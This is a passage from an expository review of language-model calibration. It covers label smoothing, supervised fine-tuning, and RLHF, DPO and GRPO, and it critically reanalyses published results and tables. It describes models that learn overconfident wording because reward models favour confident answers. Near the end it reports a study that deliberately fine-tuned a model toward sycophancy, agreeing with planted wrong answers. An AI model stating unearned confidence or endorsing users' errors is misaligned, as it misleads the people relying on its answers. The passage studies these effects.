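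Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied temperature scaling or a similar correction, no special loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. The composition of the calibration set mattered more. Adding a few texture images unrelated to any of the tasks, about a tenth of the set, made the corrected probabilities more reliable under distribution shift. Starting from a large pretrained model also helped, whatever the loss. For a single model, they recommend plain cross-entropy if a correction will follow, and label smoothing with entropy regularisation if not.

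### Label smoothing in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, so label smoothing applies to it unchanged. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions tends to leave it overconfident when the loss is plain cross-entropy. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, added label smoothing with ε = 0.1 to this step. They tested three open models on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning them on three instruction datasets. The table shows the results for one dataset, Tulu3, on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

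| Model | Accuracy without → with smoothing | ECE without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 9.6% → 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 5.0% → 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 34.1% → 2.0% |

Accuracy barely changed and ECE fell sharply. ECE also fell with the other two instruction datasets, though by less with Alpaca, where Mistral-7B's ECE went from 13.4% to 9.4%.

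With ε = 0.1, the optimal report is never more than 0.1 below the belief, so the shift in the optimal report can't explain all of the 32-percentage-point fall in Gemma 2 2B's ECE. Most of that fall must come from a change in how the model trains, such as its logits no longer growing without limit. Applying the inverse formula therefore wouldn't recover the unsmoothed model's reports.

Smoothing helped less in some small models with large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the same data, the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters, much weaker at 3 billion and weaker still at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's last layer, which computes each token's logit from a list of D internal numbers. If these numbers and the layer's weights are bounded, the total size of the logits can grow only in proportion to √D, so a model with a small D can't make any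 one logit very large. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the small probabilities of the other tokens add up, so the model has difficulty concentrating its probability on one token. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, so it benefits less from smoothing, which can only lower confidence.

Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a D of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a feature of Gemma 2 that caps the size of the logits. But by their own bound, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach. The pattern across the Llama models may well be real, but vocabulary size and D alone aren't enough to predict which models will benefit.

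Smoothing can also take a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Some implementations of plain cross-entropy save memory by not storing the whole vocabulary's logits for every position, but these often don't support smoothing because its extra term contains every logit. For 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard implementation needed 28,000 megabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a faster implementation that needs 1,164 megabytes, so memory is no longer a strong reason to leave smoothing out.

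## Supervised fine-tuning with an unchanged cross-entropy loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, the first and much larger round of training on general text. This loss is strictly proper and SFT adds nothing to it, so the optimal report for each token is still the model's belief about what the writer of the example would put there. If SFT makes a model overconfident, the cause must be the learning process or the choice of examples.

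*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier papers for the view that post-training, usually SFT followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), significantly degrades calibration. But this combines SFT, which has a proper loss, with RLHF, which doesn't, and studies of SFT alone have reached opposite conclusions.

### How near the optimum a model has to be

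A strictly proper loss guarantees calibration at its exact optimum, which real networks don't reach. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough. For a yes-or-no event, the model needs a small post-processing gap, meaning that adding the best smooth correction to its reported probabilities would hardly lower the expected squared loss. "Smooth" means that the corrections to any two reports differ by no more than the reports do.

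They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, s. This is the largest possible value of E[(y − r)w(r)], where the weights w(r) lie between −1 and 1 and vary no faster than the reports. The theorem is

s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s.

Suppose a model reports 0.7 on every question and is right on 60% of them. Then s is 0.1, and subtracting 0.1 from every report lowers the squared loss by 0.01, which is s². Now suppose an event always has a probability of one half, but the model reports 0.6 in half the cases and 0.4 in the rest. The ECE is again 0.1, and the best correction again lowers the loss by 0.01. But s is only 0.01, because the weights on 0.4 and 0.6 can differ by at most 0.2, so the two opposite errors nearly cancel. In general, a gap of 0.01 means s is between 0.005 and 0.1, and a gap of 0.0001 means s is at most 0.01.

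The proof is short. Adding a correction c(r) changes the expected squared loss by

−2E[(y − r)c(r)] + E[c(r)²].

The first term can lower the loss by at most 2s, and the second can only raise it, so the gap is at most 2s. The other bound comes from the correction s·w(r), where w are the weights that attain s. The first term is then −2s² and the second is at most s², so the loss falls by at least s².

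For cross-entropy, the corrections apply to the logits. The bounds become 2s² ≤ gap ≤ 4s, with s now measured on the logits. In the first example, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.023, just above the theorem's lower bound of 0.02.

Some models can't reach a small gap, however long they train. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half the cases are negatives spread evenly from −3 to 1 on some measurement, and half are positives spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No S-curve matches these steps, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy is severely miscalibrated, even though logistic regression could have been perfectly calibrated by reporting 0.5 everywhere. A deep network can represent a simple correction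 with a few more layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained one to have made it already, though they offer this as a heuristic and have not proved it.

### Free-text answers

The answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one sentence is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead measures confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense, too, exactly when no correction would lower its loss. If a model is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its most common answer a little less likely.

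To make that correction, the network must be able to predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for trivia but not for a long calculation. In tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. So calibration can fail under a proper loss even without overfitting.

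Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: one with pretraining only, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that SFT needn't harm calibration much.

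### Small datasets and better-informed writers

The theorem concerns the loss over all the cases a model may be given, so it doesn't rule out the overfitting seen in image classifiers. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the training loss is nearly equal to this loss when the dataset is massive. The two can diverge when a developer trains on the same few thousand examples many times.

Suppose a model's evidence justifies a probability of 0.7 for the right answer to a certain kind of question. If the model memorises the training answers and raises the probability it reports to 0.99, its loss on those examples falls from 0.36 to 0.01. If it is equally confident on new questions of the same kind, its expected loss there rises from 0.61 to 1.39. Futami and Nitanda bound this effect for yes-or-no predictions by showing that the smooth calibration error on new cases is at most the error on the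 training set plus a second term. That term grows with the range of functions the model can represent and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

New cases may also differ in kind from the fine-tuning examples. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) draws on theory that links a network's calibration on unfamiliar data to how varied its internal features are. Fine-tuning can make these features less varied, which may be one reason SFT harms calibration.

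Another possible cause is that the writer of an example knew more than the model does. Suppose a doctor opens every answer with "This is certainly" and then names a disease. All the targets contain these words, so the optimal probability for them is 1, whatever the model knows about medicine. For the name of the disease, the optimal probability is still the model's belief, perhaps 0.4. The token probabilities can thus match the model's beliefs while the wording expresses certainty. Likewise, if the doctor writes "95%" and is right 95% of the time, the model learns to write "95%" beside answers it gets right 40% of the time, because the loss compares the stated number with the doctor's and doesn't depend on whether the model's own answer is right.

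There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2024 suggestion that models overstate their confidence because they imitate how people express uncertainty. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can lead a model to make things up, but that finding is about wrong answers and doesn't show what happens to the model's probabilities.

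### Examples the model already knew

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how a model's existing knowledge affects its calibration after SFT. They repeatedly sampled the model's answers to each question under ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was right under every prompt, and as unknown if no sample was ever right. They left out the rest. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets of questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, varying the proportion of known to unknown questions.

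ECE rose with the share of known questions, and replacing even one in five unknown questions with a known one raised it. When the model trained only on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, ending above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The same pattern appeared in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

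The way the questions were sorted may explain part of this. The model's top answer to every known question is right by construction, so reporting a probability near 1 is well calibrated for that set. If the model keeps that confidence on test questions but gets only 80% of them right, its ECE is about 0.20. Unknown questions have the opposite bias, since the model's top answer is always wrong, and training on them may just offset overconfidence the model already had. A random sample containing both kinds gave an ECE between the two. Removing known questions from real datasets didn't reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on the ARC-Challenge science questions but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

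Wang and colleagues therefore keep all the data but add a calibration term, such as label smoothing, to the loss on known examples only. Their method, CogCalib, treats an example as known while its current loss is below a threshold that they update during training. The table shows ECE for Llama3-8B on five multiple-choice tests, with label smoothing as the added term.

| ECE, % | Plain SFT | SFT, then temperature scaling | CogCalib |
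|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

With selective smoothing, accuracy stayed level or rose by up to two percentage points. Smoothing every example lowered accuracy, apparently because it interfered with learning the new material. Like label smoothing in image classifiers, selective smoothing is improper and works by offsetting overconfidence from training. It also means the simple formula for recovering the model's belief from its report no longer applies, because the report itself determines whether the example is smoothed.

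These results show considerable overconfidence after plain SFT but don't establish that SFT caused it, because Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and their tables include no ECE from before fine-tuning.

### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Two 2026 studies measured calibration both before and after SFT, and both found that SFT improved it a great deal. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence.

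Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, 2026). One task was to answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and the other was to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They defined confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision.

| ECE, % | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
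|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, 4B | 21.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Moderation, 1.7B | 16.2 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| Moderation, 4B | 24.3 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| Moderation, 8B | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |

SFT also gave the lowest ECE on two related tests that the models had not trained on. GRPO was about three percentage points more accurate on average, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's small fall in ECE to that extra accuracy.

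Besides using a different loss, the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the SFT models learned to give the decision at once. When the starting models reasoned first, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of samples. When Yaldiz and colleagues swapped in reasoning that led to a different answer, the decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. The token therefore mostly repeats a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Without reasoning, its probability still has to reflect the uncertainty about the answer, and SFT becomes ordinary classification with a proper loss.

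Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and seven tasks. For four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

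| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The change is clearest on trivia. Xie and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence. Before SFT, the fifth-lowest group had a confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of 45%. After SFT, the corresponding group had a confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 44%.

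On average, GRPO lowered ECE slightly and barely changed AUROC, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that GRPO, like DPO, made confidence less reliable. DPO also lowered ECE, but it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

SFT succeeded here partly because of the training data. Xie and colleagues included the model's own right and wrong answers, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. Cross-entropy on that token is the log score for whether the answer is correct, so the training directly rewarded honest confidence. For mathematics and trivia, they also trained on the model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. An ordinary SFT run, on other people's answers and with no questions about correctness,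 might produce worse calibration and accuracy.

### Why the verdicts differ

The starting model matters a lot. The Qwen3 models were already extremely overconfident, and Xie and colleagues note that theirs had been through GRPO before they received it, so training with a proper loss had plenty of error to remove. SFT can do little to improve the calibration of a well-calibrated pretrained model and could worsen it. Repetition probably matters too, since Xie and colleagues went through their 35,000 examples only about one and a half times. But Yaldiz and colleagues got good results with 500 examples, so a small dataset doesn't always do harm.

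The effect of SFT on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested SFT on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, where answers run to many tokens. Across six models and twelve confidence measures, it found that calibration got worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, so these figures aren't comparable with ECE.

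The near-even split may also be partly an artefact. The results for average token probability and average token entropy are almost equal in size but opposite in sign, for instance +0.209 and −0.208 for one translation model. This would happen if entropy, which is high when a model is unsure, was compared without reversing its sign. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

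The study also found, without relying on that count, that average token probabilities rose with each pass through the data, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose and quality fell over the course of SFT in 51% of test answers, while the reverse happened in only 12%. A long answer contains many tokens of style and phrasing, and a model can assign these higher probabilities without becoming more likely to be right.

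Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which guarantees only that honest token probabilities have the lowest expected loss on cases like the training examples. The guarantee doesn't cover memorised examples, unrepresentative data, or percentages the model has learned to write by imitation.

The shift caused by a class weight can be calculated from the weight and reversed, but overconfidence from overfitting has to be estimated from outcomes, and the estimate may not carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions, then fitted a temperature on held-out questions from the same set. Applying that temperature to OpenBookQA raised expected calibration error from 12.7% to 40.7%.

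## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the strictly proper cross-entropy loss, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually follows it, instead rewards a language model for answers that people prefer. The reward does not depend on whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. RLHF can therefore distort the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, making them more extreme because probability moves towards whatever earns the most reward. It can also raise the confidence the model states in words, if the reward favours confident wording.

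### The reward model and the penalty

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. If R is the score, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. This is the cross-entropy for predicting which answer people prefer, so a well-fitted reward model has score gaps equal to the log odds of preference. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than B.

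The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and without any restraint the language model would drift towards text that exploits them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer y the probability π0(y) and the new model gives it π(y), the objective is

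Σ_y π(y)R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The developer chooses its weight, β.

To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

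β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

Z does not depend on π, and the sum is now the KL divergence from π*, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model.

### From a belief of 0.7 to a report of 0.992

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and these are its beliefs. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model can't tell on which questions of this kind A is wrong, so A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. With β = 0.1, the new probability of A is

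0.7e⁷ / (0.7e⁷ + 0.3e³) ≈ 0.992.

The same formula gives the optimal report for other beliefs and for a much heavier penalty.

| Belief in A | Optimal probability of A, β = 1 | Optimal probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 |

Without the penalty, a model that believes A is correct with probability p and answers A with probability r would earn pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) on average. This equals 1 minus the expected absolute score, so the best report would be 1 for every belief above one half. The penalty keeps the report from reaching 1 and gives each belief its own optimal report, so the belief can in principle be recovered from the report. In practice, an analyst would need to know β and the reward for every answer, and would have to distinguish reports as close as 0.9994 and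 0.99996.

Real rewards follow people's preferences, and training sharpens these in the same way. If 60% of people prefer A and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 turns the preference odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the new model answers A 98% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it also makes the model strongly favour one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is right.

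A reward doesn't have to change the probabilities of the answers, though. Suppose it depends only on politeness, and the starting model is equally likely to be polite whichever answer it gives. The exponential factor then multiplies the total weight of A and of B by the same amount, so after normalisation 0.7 stays 0.7. The probabilities are distorted when the reward favours some answers over others, or when the rewarded style is more common with some answers than with others. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which neither guarantees nor rules out calibration for models trained with RLHF. Their proof considers corrections that could lower the loss by reweighting the answers. The RLHF optimum reweights them in the same exponential form, but with weights chosen to raise the reward.

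### Early measurements

The best-known evidence is a pair of diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plot GPT-4's accuracy against the probability it gave to each option on a subset of MMLU. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase. But post-training also included rule-based rewards, such as rewards for refusing harmful requests, and the diagrams don't show how much each part of post-training contributed.

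In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran what they called a quick experiment on an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but the RLHF model looked very badly calibrated. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

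One temperature can undo the change exactly if each answer's reward is c times the logarithm of its starting probability. By the formula for the optimum, the new probabilities are then proportional to π0(y)^(1 + c/β), so the right temperature is 1 + c/β. In the worked example with β = 0.1, no single temperature works, because restoring a belief of 0.7 takes a temperature of 5.7 and restoring a belief of 0.9 takes 4.6. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot repair.

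Newer models show the same pattern. *DiCal* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU after pretraining and that its post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Average ECE on MMLU rose from 0.06 to 0.22. To test whether the chat format caused the increase, they also gave the instruction-tuned models the plain prompt used for the pretrained ones. ECE was still 0.19, so most of the increase came from training. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

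Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem either. Across more than 650 combinations of model, task and answer style, Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were overconfident. Among these overconfident models, the more accurate ones were better calibrated only to the extent that their higher accuracy left less room for overconfidence.

### Whether the probability of "yes" is still a belief

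All these measurements treat the probability that a model gives an answer as its belief that the answer is right. That interpretation makes sense for a model trained to predict text, but RLHF trains the model to choose what to say. A person who is 70% sure the answer is yes, and can say only one word, should say "yes" every time, and doing so would not make them overconfident. On this view, the GPT-4 diagrams show that the token probabilities now reflect the model's choice of what to say rather than its belief, and the model may still hold a calibrated belief that it would state if asked.

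The worked example supports the first half of this objection, since the best policy for a model with a belief of 0.7 is to report 0.992. But even if the objection is right, users lose the benefit of pretraining's direct reward for honest token probabilities. After RLHF, they have to rely on a stated number that may have had no such training.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether the confidence a model states is better calibrated than its own probabilities. They asked five chat models questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). As a stand-in for the model's own probabilities, which most of the developers did not release, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared that share with verbalised confidence, asking either for one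 answer with a probability or for four guesses with a probability each, and keeping the most likely guess. The table averages the expected calibration error (ECE) over the three question sets.

| Model | Share of sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
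| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Asking only for a number helped a little, except with Claude 1. Most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, which makes the model consider alternatives before settling on one.

The stated numbers compare less favourably on the Brier score. On TriviaQA, after temperature scaling of both measures, the stated numbers from four guesses scored worse than the sampled answers for all five models. The difference was tiny for GPT-4 (0.081 against 0.077) but larger for Llama-2 (0.182 against 0.156). On TruthfulQA the stated numbers were clearly better for every model. The TriviaQA results show that the sampled answers still contained useful information about whether the models were right.

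Tian and colleagues did not test whether RLHF improves the calibration of models' stated confidence. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B's ECE on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved from 0.65 for the pretrained model to 0.28 for the instruction-tuned one. This result covers one small model on one task, the pretrained model was extremely poorly calibrated, and Cataneo doesn't specify whether the figures use stated confidence or token probabilities.

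A broader comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues points the other way. They used three methods to ask their six pairs of models for confidence, and the instruction-tuned version in its chat format did worse in all 18 comparisons. The table gives MMLU averages over the six models, with the letter probabilities from their first experiment for reference.

| Confidence measure | ECE, pretrained | ECE, instruction-tuned |
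|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Their test was harder than Tian and colleagues' because the model had to rate each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that gives a probability of 90% every time would get an ECE of 0.65. The high figures therefore show mainly that the models failed to reject wrong answers. That failure matters less when a model rates only the answer it would have chosen.

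In Cataneo's main experiment, the instruction-tuned model received a prompt stating that an external check put the confidence in its answer at 25%. The model reported that figure when ordered to, but when asked "How confident are you?", it reported 65% on average. A number that depends so much on the form of the request can't be a simple readout of a belief. Asking a model for its confidence is often worth trying, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that the model always has an intact, calibrated belief to report.

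### Reward models prefer confident answers

In ordinary RLHF, the reward for a stated probability is the score the reward model gives to the text containing it. Nothing makes this score a proper scoring rule. The reward model scores each answer separately, so its scores don't measure whether answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, directly tested how reward models treat confidence scores. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and attached random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. A system prompt explained the scale. The scores carried no information about the answers, so any preference for high scores on the worse answers is a bias.

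The table shows results for two reward models, ArmoRM and one trained from Llama 3, and for Tulu 2, a language model trained with DPO. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because its probabilities give the reward, up to a constant, as β log(π(y)/π0(y)).

| Share of pairs in which the model preferred… | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the better answer, with no scores attached | 92% | 83% | 75% |
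| high confidence over low, on the same better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| high confidence over low, on the same worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| the worse answer with high confidence over the better one with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

ArmoRM picked the better answer 92% of the time on the original pairs, but only about 40% of the time when the worse answer came with high stated confidence and the better answer with low stated confidence. Tulu 2 had the same bias toward high stated confidence, but it was much weaker.

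This is an auxiliary term that depends only on the report, and the RLHF optimum shows how large its effect can be. Suppose the starting model writes "90%" a fifth of the time and "60%" otherwise, and the reward model scores "90%" higher by 0.3. With β = 0.1, the odds of writing "90%" rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the new model writes it 83% of the time.

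Models express confidence in words as well as numbers, and a reward model can penalise hedges without favouring the most emphatic wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, which don't mention confidence, 0.82 to statements with a marker of certainty and −1.86 to statements with a hedge. People also relied least on hedged statements, 10% of the time, compared with 86% for plain statements and 89% for those with a marker of certainty. Sampling at the highest temperature did not remove the language models' preference for expressions of certainty over hedges, so temperature scaling may correct token probabilities without fixing this problem.

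### Changing the reward to match confidence with quality

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias. PPO-M changes the reward model. They took an existing reward model and trained it further on answers with random confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

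The existing preference labels are enough for this training, so no one has to supply correct answers. After it, the Llama 3 reward model scored high confidence higher on 38% of the worse answers, down from 94%. It still scored the better answer higher in 82% of the original pairs.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score R with a running average A of recent scores. The final reward is

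R + 2(R − A)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores above average earns more if the model was confident, and one that scores below average earns more if it was not. However, the formula is a straight line in s, so it has the same flaw as the absolute score. If the model's answers to some kind of question score above average in expectation, the best report is 1, and otherwise it is 0. PPO-C counters the bias towards confidence but gives no incentive for an honest 0.7.

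They trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with both methods and tested stated confidence on six question sets. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The comparison also included ordinary PPO and a control that asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts but kept the biased reward model. These are the average ECEs over the six sets:

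| | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO, asking for confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, direct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama3, reasoning | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

In Leng and colleagues' results, ordinary PPO lowered ECE in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and question set, which doesn't support their statement that it worsened calibration. ECE fell partly because accuracy rose. On GSM8K with reasoning, for example, Llama3's accuracy went from 55% to 74% and its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. Both ECEs are about what a model would get by stating almost complete confidence every time, so the improvement came from more correct answers.

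The control is a better test of the mechanism. Ordinary PPO training didn't include requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little opportunity to affect it. When training included these requests, Llama3's average ECE was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary PPO, while Mistral's hardly changed. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore good for Llama3 but weak for Mistral.

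Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of the 24 combinations and PPO-C lowered it in all 24, with similar accuracy and similar scores on two tests of conversational ability. The models learned to express less confidence overall, but they did not learn much about which answers were likely to be right. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose in only 13 combinations with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C, and it mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

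Leng and colleagues extended DPO by training a DPO version of Mistral-7B directly on pairs with high and low confidence scores. AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of prompt and question set, for example from 0.53 to 0.72 on GSM8K with reasoning. ECE fell in 11 of them, such as from 0.29 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA with direct answers. Part of that last drop came from the additional data, because a control trained on the same answers without confidence scores had an ECE of 0.21.

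### Fine-tuning towards agreement

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so RLHF can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's view even when it is wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy directly would also harm calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo then measured the model's calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions.

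| Model | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the one fine-tuned on correct answers). Despite the title, the experiment found no collapse, but it doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. The training was short, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand, so the reward had to overcome a strong tendency to correct such answers. Part of the reward was for confident wording, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the option letters, so a rise in stated confidence would not have appeared in these figures.

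### Confidence in the model's own answers

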